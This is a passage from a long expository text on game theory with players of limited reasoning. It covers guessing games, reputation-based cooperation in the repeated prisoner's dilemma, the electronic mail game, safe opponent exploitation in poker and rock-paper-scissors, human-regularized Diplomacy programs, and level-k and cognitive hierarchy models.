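x = (2/3) × [50q + (1 − q)x], which gives x = 100q/(1 + 2q).

When q is 0.1, the unlimited players guess 8.3 and the average is 12.5. If they had stayed at 0, the naive players would have raised the average only to 5, so the unlimited players add 7.5, more than the naive players do. An average of 5 makes 3.3 the best guess, but when nine tenths of the players guess 3.3, the average rises to 8, which makes 5.3 the best guess. Each rise in the average is 60 percent as large as the one before, and the rises add up to 12.5.

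Choices in this game are strategic complements, meaning a player's best choice rises and falls with the others' choices. Speculators are in a similar position when they buy an overpriced asset because they expect others to keep buying it.

How much a player loses by ignoring the naive players depends on the payoff rule. With a single prize for the closest guess, even a small error can lose the whole prize, and an unlimited player who keeps to the equilibrium guess of 0 loses to everyone who guesses 8.3. If the organisers instead deducted the square of each player's distance from the target, the loss would be about 69 points when q is 0.1 and about 1 point when q is 0.01, falling roughly with the square of the doubt, as in the auction.

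### Substitutes: when others' errors cancel

When other farmers plant more wheat, the price falls and each farmer does better to plant less. Such choices are called strategic substitutes. The guessing game also has strategic substitutes if the best choice is changed to 100 minus two thirds of the average. The equilibrium is then 60, because 100 minus two thirds of 60 is 60.

If a tenth of the players choose 50 and the others stay at 60, the average is 59. When the average is below 60, the best choice is above 60, so the unlimited players choose about 60.4, which raises the average to about 59.4. They offset part of the naive players' error, whereas in the first game they added to it.

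| Share who choose 50 | Complements: unlimited players' guess | Complements: average | Substitutes: unlimited players' choice | Substitutes: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 percent | 1.0 | 1.5 | 60.04 | 59.9 |
| 10 percent | 8.3 | 12.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| 25 percent | 16.7 | 25 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 |

These figures exaggerate the contrast a little, because 50 is much further from 0 than from 60. A fairer measure is how far the average moves from the equilibrium towards 50, the average if everyone were naive. With a tenth of the players naive, it moves 25 percent of the way under complements and about 6 percent under substitutes.

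*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) drew this contrast for economies in which people differ in their ability to form expectations. Naive people have a disproportionate influence when people gain by doing what others do (strategic complements), and sophisticated people have a disproportionate influence when people lose by doing so. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) applied the result for complements to macroeconomic models. Laboratory guessing games fit the pattern in larger groups. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) notes that play strays further from equilibrium under complements, although *The effect of strategic environment and group size in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger, 2015) found the difference with eight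 players and not with two.

Under substitutes, naive players have little effect on the average, but only because unlimited players adjust to offset them. If every unlimited player left this to the others and stayed at 60, the average would be 59.

The two-person auction is a game of weak complements. If the seller's lowest ask falls by 0.09, the buyer's best bid falls by 0.03, and a seller who foresees this lowers her ask by another 0.01. Each response is much smaller than the change that caused it, so it hardly mattered whether the able seller knew of the buyer's suspicion.

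### Cooperation from a small chance of tit for tat

The effect of a small doubt can also grow because players have a reason to imitate the type of person others suspect they are. Camerer and Fehr, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that a minority can determine how a group behaves if its behavior gives the majority an incentive to copy it. The classic example is the prisoner's dilemma played for a known number of rounds.

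In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) call the players Row and Column. In each round, both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. Because *a* + *b* is less than 2, taking turns exploiting each other is worse for the players than cooperating every round. The examples below use *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.

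Suppose they play 1,000 rounds. If both reason backward from the last round, a method called backward induction, they defect in every round and end with 0 each instead of the 1,000 each would get by always cooperating. Yet people in experiments often cooperated for much of such a game, and Kreps and his co-authors wanted to know whether rational, self-interested players could do the same.

If Column believes there is a small probability, δ, that Row can play only tit for tat, the backward induction argument no longer holds before the final round, because Column's current move may affect Row's next one.

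Assume to begin with that a rational Row would always defect. Column can defect throughout, or she can cooperate until Row defects and, if he never does, defect in the last round. With n rounds to play, the first plan earns her 1.5 against tit for tat and 0 against the rational Row. The second earns n + 0.5 against tit for tat and −1 against the rational Row. On average the second plan is better by

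δn − 1.

With two rounds left, cooperation is worth trying only if δ is above 1/2, but with 1,000 rounds left, δ only has to be above 1/1,000. She can lose at most 1 by trying, because she stops as soon as Row defects, while the possible gain grows with each remaining round. With 1,000 rounds left and a δ of 0.1, she expects to gain 99.

A rational Row who expects Column to try cooperation then has a reason not to defect. If he defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, he reveals that he is rational. The backward induction applies from then on and both earn nothing more, so defecting gets him at most 1.5. If he behaves like tit for tat instead, he protects his false reputation for playing that strategy and can keep the cooperation going.

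Kreps and colleagues worked out how long he protects it. Let q be Column's current probability that Row is the tit-for-tat player, with n rounds left. Their argument runs as follows:

- If Column cooperated in the last round, she can expect at least qn + b by cooperating until Row defects and defecting from then on. If she defected in the last round, she can expect at least q(n − 1) + 2b.
- Both guarantees still hold if the rational Row plays tit for tat. In that case his total stays within a − b of hers, because he always copies her previous move. He can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
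- Suppose Column has just cooperated. If Row defects, he gets at most a now and nothing later. If he cooperates, he gets at least b now and q(n − 2) + 3b − a later.

Cooperating is therefore certain to be better for Row when

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

Until that point the rational Row and the tit-for-tat Row behave identically, so Column learns nothing and q stays at δ. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives 72, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Row plays tit for tat for at least the first 928, whichever kind of player he is. Column can guarantee herself at least 927 by cooperating until Row defects. If she defected throughout, as in the original equilibrium, she would earn 1.5 in the first round and nothing in the other 999.

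Column might still defect now and then, but each defection lowers her payoff, and she won't accept a total payoff below what she can guarantee herself. So when δ is 0.1, there are at most 236 rounds in which either player defects, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another is better for both, they don't defect until the last 73 rounds, or about the last 700 when δ is 0.01.

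The true numbers are probably much smaller. Kreps and his co-authors point out that if Column were certain she faced tit for tat, the same formula would allow defection in the last 10 rounds, but she would defect only in the last one.

Only some doubts give a player reason to cooperate. If Column suspects that Row might cooperate unconditionally, that gives her no reason to cooperate, because her best reply to such a player is to exploit him. Kreps and colleagues also considered the milder suspicion that the other player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player has this suspicion, and everyone knows that the suspicious player has the usual preferences, both still defect throughout. If both have it, they can cooperate until near the end, but constant defection is still an equilibrium.

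Players can also be unsure about the game rather than each other. Neyman, whose automata cooperated because they couldn't count the rounds, proves in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible, even if no one suspects anyone of irrationality.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Their result supports the model's motive, protecting a reputation for cooperating, more than its details, because people can act on that motive without calculating any of these bounds.

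### Doubt about doubt

This can happen even when no player is bounded. Suppose that everyone in the guessing game is unlimited, but each player wrongly believes that a tenth of the others (q = 0.1) will guess 50, and thinks that all the unlimited players share this belief. Everyone then guesses 100q/(1 + 2q), or 8.3. They expect an average of 12.5, but the actual average is 8.3, so the target is 5.6. They all tie, and anyone who knew the truth could have won the whole prize by guessing 5.6.

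An observer who saw only the guesses might think the players were poor at reasoning, when their only mistake was misjudging each other. The players would correct this mistake before a second game after seeing the published average, but they have to make their first guesses without it.

The doubt can also be about what other players believe. Suppose a player knows that nobody is naive, but thinks that everyone else holds the mistaken belief. She expects the others to guess 8.3, so she guesses 5.6. If everyone is in her position and one player realises it, that player guesses 3.7. Each further level of "she thinks that they think" multiplies the guess by two thirds, so after ten levels it is about 0.14. In the two-person auction, each level reduces the change in the offers to a third of its previous size. In either game, a player with unlimited computing power can ignore doubts that are enough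 levels removed.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is different because doubts about what the other player knows can sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Row is rational and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that she knows. Row plays tit for tat until near the end, hoping Column will believe he is committed to it. Column plays along because she benefits too. If Row does know that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that he does, Row still pretends, although he knows she sees through it, and Column still plays along in case he doesn't know that she does. Cooperation survives however many such levels of knowledge are added, short of common knowledge that Row is not committed to tit for tat.

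So even if a player with unlimited computing power is certain of the other player's ability, and knows that the other is certain of hers, her best strategy may still be to deviate from the equilibrium of the original game.

### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows most starkly how different many levels of knowledge can be from common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz used a version in which half of all messages get lost, but the result is stranger when messages rarely get lost.

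Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, describes it with two generals who face an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is weak and the other general also attacks, and −2 otherwise. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. Only the first general learns the enemy's strength, and a weak enemy sets off the same automatic exchange of messages and confirmations. Suppose each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

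If the second general receives nothing, he is 99 percent sure that the enemy is strong, so he stays put. Suppose the first general has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost (a probability of 1 percent), or it arrived and the reply was lost (0.99 percent). She therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that he received nothing and will stay put. Even if he would attack after receiving the message, attacking would lose her about 0.51 on average, so she stays put too. The same reasoning then applies to each higher number of messages in turn, as it did in the other version.

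Even if only one message in a million gets lost, and the generals typically exchange about a million messages, neither will attack. Whoever is waiting for a reply always thinks it at least as likely as not that their own last message never arrived, a doubt that common knowledge would remove.

The effect of the doubt doesn't shrink here as it does in the guessing game, because a general must either attack or stay put. A player who expects slightly higher guesses raises her own by two thirds as much, but a general won't attack at all if the chance that the other will stay put is just over one half. *Faulty Communication* shows that the same failure occurs when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups that meet publicly but never assemble everyone at once.

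Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would behave like this after a long exchange of messages. Strzalecki explains this intuition by dropping the assumption that everyone can follow the argument. Suppose each general can take only a limited number of reasoning steps and believes the other takes fewer. The least sophisticated general takes no steps and always attacks. A general who takes one step sees that attacking is a mistake if there have been no messages, but otherwise still attacks. Each extra step can make a general refuse to attack after at most one more message.

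How far the refusal to attack spreads depends on what the generals believe about each other. If each expects the other to reason at exactly one level below their own, the most sophisticated generals attack only after a very long exchange of messages. But if even sophisticated generals think the other is quite likely to be several levels below them, the refusal stops spreading, and there is some number of messages after which generals of every level attack.

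The result extends to generals with no limit on their reasoning, provided that they think more than two thirds of the others are limited. Attacking a weak enemy earns 1 if the other general also attacks and loses 2 if not, so its expected payoff is positive only when the chance of support is above 2/3. An unlimited general can follow Rubinstein's argument to the end and still attack, because she expects most of the others to stop long before that. If she were certain that the others would also follow it to the end, she would not attack.

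The conclusion depends on what the simplest generals do. It still holds if they wait for a fixed number of messages, however large, before attacking. But if they never attack, there is an equilibrium in which nobody else attacks either. A general who knows only that the others are limited can't tell which of these cases she is in, just as the buyer who knew only that the seller was bounded couldn't tell which way to move his bid.

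Strzalecki compares the theory with an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer, in which people played a version of the game several times with changing partners. In the early repetitions, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. With practice, people required more and more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the design allowed. They may have become better at reasoning, or come to expect better reasoning from others. A player with unlimited computing power would not have needed the practice, but her best strategy would still have been to attack in the early repetitions and stop later, because the other players' behavior changed.

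## Exploiting a weaker opponent, and the risk in it

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who doubts her opponent's ability still has a good reason to play her equilibrium strategy, because it earns her at least the value of the game on average, however he plays. If she deviates to profit from his mistakes, she gives up that guarantee.

### What equilibrium play guarantees

The guarantee follows from the definition of equilibrium. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is his best reply to hers, and because he gains exactly what she loses, it is also the worst he can do to her. Any other strategy of his leaves her at least as well off. Her equilibrium strategy therefore has an exploitability of zero, meaning that no opponent can push her payoff below the value of the game.

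A player in a zero-sum game doesn't have to guess which equilibrium her opponent has in mind. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, note that any equilibrium strategy for one player in such a game forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and that all these equilibria have the same value. In the double auction, by contrast, a buyer playing the linear equilibrium and a seller playing the fixed-price one may never trade.

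The double auction offers no comparable protection. A buyer with value 0.9 expects to earn 0.211 from his equilibrium bid of 0.683, but he earns nothing if the seller always asks 0.7. His bid guarantees only that he won't lose money, as does any other bid up to 0.9. He therefore gives up no guarantee by lowering his bid to 0.60, and he only has to consider which bid is likely to earn more.

With three players, the guarantee can fail even if the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose each player shows heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them, and if all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, and each player then earns 0 on average. But if two players always show heads, a third who keeps choosing at random is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. The other two need not be conspiring or even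 aware of what they are doing. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe the best strategy in zero-sum games with more than two players as an open question, even for very small games.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors where the loser pays the winner 1, the only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. This earns 0 on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock.

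Suppose a player thinks that her opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If she always plays paper, she wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so she earns 0.25 a round. But an opponent who predicts this will play scissors every time, and she will lose 1 a round.

Let q be the probability that her model of him is right. If he is otherwise someone who foresees her strategy and makes the best reply to it, always playing paper earns

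0.25q − (1 − q),

which is positive only when q is above 0.8. The threshold is this high because the second opponent responds to whatever she does. If she merely suspected that he might always play scissors, she could play rock, which breaks even against the first opponent and beats the second.

She could also play paper in only some rounds, say a tenth, and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. That cuts both the possible gain and the possible loss to a tenth, so she still needs to be 80 percent sure.

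A better compromise is to drop scissors, which is her worst choice against someone who favours rock, and play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third:

| Her strategy | Average against the opponent who favours rock | Average against the opponent who foresees her strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper in 1/3 of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| Always paper in 1/2 of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 0.125 | −0.5 |
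| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The mixture of paper and rock earns twice as much as the first mixture in the table for the same risk. It is better than equilibrium play whenever q is above 2/3, so the 80 percent threshold applies only if she is limited to always playing paper, playing the equilibrium, or mixing those two.

Playing only to avoid losses is also a poor way to win a tournament. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) used 25 programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which played 1,000 rounds against every other. The equilibrium player, which chose at random, came 20th. The other 24 tried to predict their opponents, and most won more from the weak programs than they lost to the strong ones.

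### Restricted Nash responses

A player who knows exactly how her opponent falls short can play her best reply. The 2019 paper *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* studies such a case, with a rational player facing one who looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by a rough estimate. In Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game, the rational player's winnings rose steadily as those estimates became less accurate. But most players have only a model of their opponent, which may be wrong.

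Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response for this situation. The player pretends she is in a modified game where the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and otherwise may do whatever he likes. Only he knows which case applies. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) adds that the free opponent is rational and knows what she believes. Her equilibrium strategy in the modified game is the restricted Nash response.

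This is the same construction as the larger auction game with cost-askers and able sellers. In that game p was the buyer's belief, but Johanson and colleagues treat it as an adjustable parameter. Setting p to 0 gives the player an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives her a best reply to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is the equilibrium strategy until p reaches 2/3, then the mixture of paper and rock until p reaches 8/9, and always paper after that.

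They also proved that no strategy with the same exploitability, or less, earns more against the model. The player's payoff in the modified game is

p × (her earnings against the model) + (1 − p) × (value of the game − her exploitability),

because the free opponent always does his worst. If another strategy earned more against the model and was no more exploitable, it would make this total larger, so the first strategy could not have been the best one.

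They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10^17 states. Since that was too many to solve, they grouped similar hands together to get a game with about 6 billion. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response to every model. They then played these against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5. The most flawed of the seven was A60. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750:

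| Strategy | Against A60 | Against PsOpti4, a stronger program | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −442 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −17 | 78 |
| CFR5, near equilibrium | 93 | 36 | 56 |

The best response won a very large amount from A60 but lost to every other program. The restricted response won almost three quarters less from A60, but that was still six times as much as CFR5 won, and its worst loss to any program was 45, compared with 701 for the best response. Johanson and colleagues had chosen p to keep the restricted response's exploitability near 100.

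Even a small error in the model could reduce winnings considerably. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106, but the best response to S1399 won only 75. Restricted responses to the same two programs won 111 and 105 against S1239. A restricted response can't rely on quirks that only one version of a program has, since that would leave it open to the free opponent.

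Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off exactly in Leduc hold'em, a form of poker small enough to solve. Against an opponent who called too often, setting p to 1/2 captured 46 percent of the possible gain with 6 percent of the best response's exploitability. They also confirmed that simple mixtures offer a poor trade-off. A player who chose by coin toss each hand between the equilibrium strategy and a best response to the model had an exploitability of up to 2.04 chips a hand. The restricted response had an exploitability of about 0.15 chips a hand with the same model and p.

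### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response fixes the risk in advance, but a player in a long match can adjust the risk as results come in. McCracken and Bowling suggested giving her an allowance, which limits her expected loss in the next round. She uses her model to choose a strategy within that allowance. After each round, she adds what that strategy would earn on average against the opponent's actual move and subtracts the value of the game. The allowance therefore grows when the model works and shrinks when it fails. She also adds a small amount regardless of the result, which in rock-paper-scissors is 1/t for round t.

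The most she can lose overall is the sum of the free amounts. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 7.5 points, or less than 0.01 a round, and the loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer. McCracken and Bowling added this rule to each of the 24 predicting programs in turn. Fifteen scored significantly better and none significantly worse. The weakest improved most, because the rule stopped them from persisting with predictions that failed.

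Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, removed the free amount, so their player starts with an allowance of zero. She has to play an equilibrium strategy until her opponent makes a mistake that benefits her. She may then risk only what she has gained from his mistakes, so she never expects to finish below the value of the game. As Jeary and Turrini recount, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking that value, but they then disproved it.

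The method only works if the opponent gives what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. He gives a gift when he plays a strategy that fails to be a best reply to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy earns 0 against the equilibrium strategy. A player who takes no risk can therefore never exploit her opponent, even if he always plays rock.

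If the game also has a fourth choice, twig, which loses to rock, paper and scissors, then playing those three equally often is still an equilibrium strategy, but she wins 1 each time he plays twig. After one twig, she can risk that 1 by playing paper for a round. If he plays scissors, she loses it and goes back to the equilibrium strategy. If he plays rock, she wins another 1 and can then risk 2.

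The allowance must be based on expected winnings, not actual ones. Suppose she plays two rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. She plays the first at random, then plays paper in the second if she won the first and plays at random otherwise. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing. Her total is then 0 if she won the first round, and it averages 0 if she drew and −1 if she lost. Over the two rounds she loses 1/3 on average, because the winnings she risked came from luck and not from his mistakes.

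In poker she may not even know whether he made a mistake, because players usually see each other's cards only if nobody folds. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) follows this rule. She can call more often to see his cards, but that costs money too. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of this hidden behaviour a player can observe while keeping a guaranteed minimum payoff.

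The method also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which no program has for the largest forms of poker. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the answer back. Jeary and Turrini therefore replaced the value of the game with a lower standard, the worst result the player's existing approximate strategy could get. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) also consider the usual standard too strict, since strategies for large games are exploitable anyway. A player with unlimited computing power would not need the lower standard, because she could find the exact equilibrium.

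### Newer methods

Ganzfried and Sandholm did not prove how much their player would win. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved such a result in *Best of Both Worlds*, for a player willing to risk a small fixed loss. In rock-paper-scissors, her expected loss is at most 2 points, however long the match, but her winnings against an opponent with a fixed weakness eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. She only needs to see her own payoffs.

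The trader divides her play between the equilibrium strategy and a no-regret learning rule, which starts with a very small weight. If the rule could lose at most R on its own, a weight of 1/R limits the loss to about 1. When her results suggest that the equilibrium strategy is missing a large enough profit, she doubles the weight and restarts the learning rule. By then she has won enough to cover the larger possible loss.

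The guarantee means little for matches of ordinary length. For 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the formula Müller and colleagues use sets the first weight at about 1/445. Against the opponent who favours rock, the player would wait roughly 7,000 rounds for the first doubling. She would barely exploit the opponent in that match, although their method did well in tests on simple games.

Li and Huang combined restricted responses with a limit on risk. Their program plays an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It treats a weakness as real only when the evidence is statistically strong, and then assumes the smallest weakness consistent with that evidence. It computes restricted responses for several values of p, calculates the exact exploitability of each one it considers, and plays only those whose exploitability is within a set limit. If the model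 of the opponent is wrong, the program may win less, but its expected loss can't exceed that limit.

The cautious program played 800 hands of Leduc hold'em against each of 24 weak opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Over the last fifth of the hands, it won an average of 0.209 chips a hand. A program that waited for proof of a profit before switching to a full best response won 0.034. A player who knew each opponent's strategy exactly would have won 1.169, so the cautious program won about 18 percent of that amount.

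Most of the shortfall came from a lack of evidence. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent requires about a thousand relevant observations, and 800 hands provide only tens. Among the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in 1 after 800 hands and in 7 after 5,000. Unlimited computing power would not help much with this.

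Other recent programs use neural networks trained to exploit opponents. *StratFormer* (2026) starts by imitating an equilibrium strategy, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026) nearly breaks even against an equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em while winning more from weak players. Li and Huang object that such programs are only as safe as their models of the opponent.

### Opponents who feign weakness

An opponent may play badly on purpose to draw the player away from her equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, as long as she plays that strategy, he earns 0 on average whatever he does, so he can favour rock without expecting to lose by it.

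Suppose he does this for 1,000 rounds, playing rock 500 times and paper and scissors 250 times each, while she watches and keeps to the equilibrium. She then switches to fictitious play, a simple method that plays the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. She plays paper, as he expected, and he answers with scissors. Her record of him changes so slowly that she keeps playing paper for about 125 rounds and loses every one. When she finally changes to rock, he can predict that too. McCracken and Bowling point out that more sophisticated prediction reduces this problem but can't remove it, because no method can model every possible opponent.

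Gifts protect a player better than frequencies do because the opponent loses points by giving them. If he plays twig ten times to look foolish, he gives her 10 points on average. If she follows Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, she risks no more than that, so he can at most win those points back.

Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent who showed a serious weakness and then switched to the best reply once the program tried to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

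In the double auction, a seller may pretend she can't change her ask, much as Li and Deng's agents hide some of their computing power. The buyer can't protect himself by counting gifts, because the auction has no guaranteed value to measure them against. But in a single auction between strangers, the seller has no earlier rounds in which to mislead him.

### Diplomacy and the need for a human model

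Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at the same time and can rarely succeed without supporting each other's units. In the "no-press" version they aren't allowed to talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

Programs reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and two-player poker through self-play, or training against copies of themselves. In two-player zero-sum games, sound forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium that is safe against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that this guarantee fails when a game involves cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory. Players can cooperate by many conventions, and people use only some of them. For example, a program that learned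 to talk by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

The need to cooperate matters more than the number of players. Self-play also worked for six-player poker, where players have little reason to help each other, even though equilibrium play has no guarantee there.

An earlier program, DORA, had learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It was superhuman at a two-player version but did badly in the seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found that even when programs started from human play, further self-play led them away from strategies that worked with human-like players. Stopping the training early helped, as did taking candidate moves from a fixed model of human play.

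Bakhtin and colleagues built a program called Diplodocus that keeps a link to human play throughout its training. They first trained a network to imitate people's moves. During self-play, each simulated player then maximises

expected score − λ × (distance from the imitated human strategy),

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a large λ, a player behaves much like a person, and with a small λ, it mostly pursues its score.

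For example, suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, but B is worth 0.05 more. The formula predicts that they will choose B about 15 percent of the time if λ is 0.1, and about 94 percent if λ is 0.01. It therefore predicts that people will avoid a move more strongly the worse it is, even if the imitation network gives it some probability.

A player's type is their value of λ. Diplodocus looks for an equilibrium among players whose types are uncertain, then plays a strong, low-λ strategy itself. This setup resembles the larger game a defender of equilibrium would write down for the auction, but here the behaviour of the bounded types comes from records of human games.

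In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six anonymous humans, and each program played 50 games. A player's score depends on the square of the number of centres held, and seven equal players would average 14.3 percent. The fourth program, BRBot, played an approximate best response to the imitation network. The last column below gives scores from separate games among programs:

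| Program | Training | Score against humans | Score against other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play tied to human play | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a looser tie | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated humans | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 13% |

In the tournament against humans, the standard errors were 3 or 4 percentage points. That is small enough to show that DORA was clearly weaker than Diplodocus, but too large to separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The games among programs do separate them, with standard errors of about 1 point. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot suffered because it had learned to exploit blunders that the imitation network makes and people usually don't. The best responses in the poker experiments had the same fault.

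In the games among programs, the results of two intermediate programs support the case for staying close to human play. One started from human play, then trained freely, and scored 15 percent. The other started the same way but kept human-like move proposals during training and scored 20 percent.

Later in 2022, Meta extended the approach to the full game, where players negotiate in writing. Its program, Cicero, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Both programs depended on a large collection of human games. Without one, a player needs another way to predict people, such as level-k models, which assume that people reason only a few steps ahead.

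## Predicting players who reason only a few steps

Economists have built several simple models for predicting what strangers will do without a record of their past play. They often test these models on first guesses in the guessing game, where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, because nobody has yet learned from earlier rounds.

### Three forecasts of a first guess

Level-k reasoning starts with a level-0 player who ignores the other players and picks a number at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. Each higher-level player is certain that all the others are exactly one level lower and best-replies to them. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses the same formula in reverse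 to assign a level to each guess.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong relaxed that belief in 2004 with their cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of level-k players in the population is

e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. They found that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games. About 22 percent of players are then at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. A level-2 player knows the relative sizes of the two groups below her, so she expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to guess 33.3. That makes an average of 40, and she guesses 26.7. Level 3 guesses 23.9, and no level guesses below 22.3, because even the deepest thinkers expect to meet many shallow ones.

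McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors and allow correctly for everyone else's, puts the mistakes somewhere else. The more an error costs, the less often players make it. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(λ × expected payoff).

When λ is 0, players choose at random, and as λ grows, their choices approach a Nash equilibrium. The forecast also depends on how the organisers pay players. Suppose they deduct the square of each player's distance from the target from that player's payment, and λ is 0.00125. A guess 20 points from the target is then about 61 percent as likely as the target itself. Because nobody can guess below 0, players have more room to guess above a low target than below it, which raises the average. With many players, the average settles at 23.0 and the target at 15.3.

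| Model | What players believe about the others | Forecast guesses | Best guess for an unlimited player who accepts the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | All are exactly one level lower | 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on | Depends on how many players are at each level |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | A mixture of all lower levels | 33.3, 26.7, 23.9 and so on, averaging 33.5 with level 0 | 22.3 |
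| Quantal response, λ = 0.00125 | The truth, including everyone's errors | Spread around 15.3, averaging 23.0 | 15.3 |
| Nash equilibrium | The truth | 0 | 0 |

A player with unlimited computing power should work out how many people reason at each level of the level-k model and choose the best response to the whole population. If she instead reasoned at an infinitely high level, she would guess 0, which loses against any of the populations in the first three rows.

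### Unable to go further, or expecting others to stop

A guess of 22 may come from someone who can't reason beyond the second step, or from a game theorist who expects everyone else to average 33. If both learn that they are about to play against game theorists, the theorist will lower her guess, but the other player may not know how to. To predict guesses against new opponents, a forecaster therefore has to separate how far a player can reason from how far she expects others to reason.

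In the two-player guessing game, a player doesn't need any belief about what the other will do. If the guesses are x and y, the target is (x + y)/3, which is below their midpoint, so the lower guess always wins and 0 can't lose. Yet *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), citing a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel, reports that only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of the audience at economics and psychology conferences guessed 0. Most of these people had failed to see something about the game, and no belief about the other player could excuse the mistake.

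*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models how many steps a player reasons. Step k takes mental effort, c(k), which depends on the person, and has a value, v(k), which depends on the payoffs. A player behaves as if she continues until the next step takes more effort than it is worth, and the last step she takes is her cognitive bound. The level she plays depends on this bound and on how far she expects her opponent to reason. If she understands five steps but expects her opponent to play at level 2, she plays at level 3. If she understands only two steps and faces an opponent she expects to reason further, such as a professor, she plays at level 2, because she cannot work out what the professor would do.

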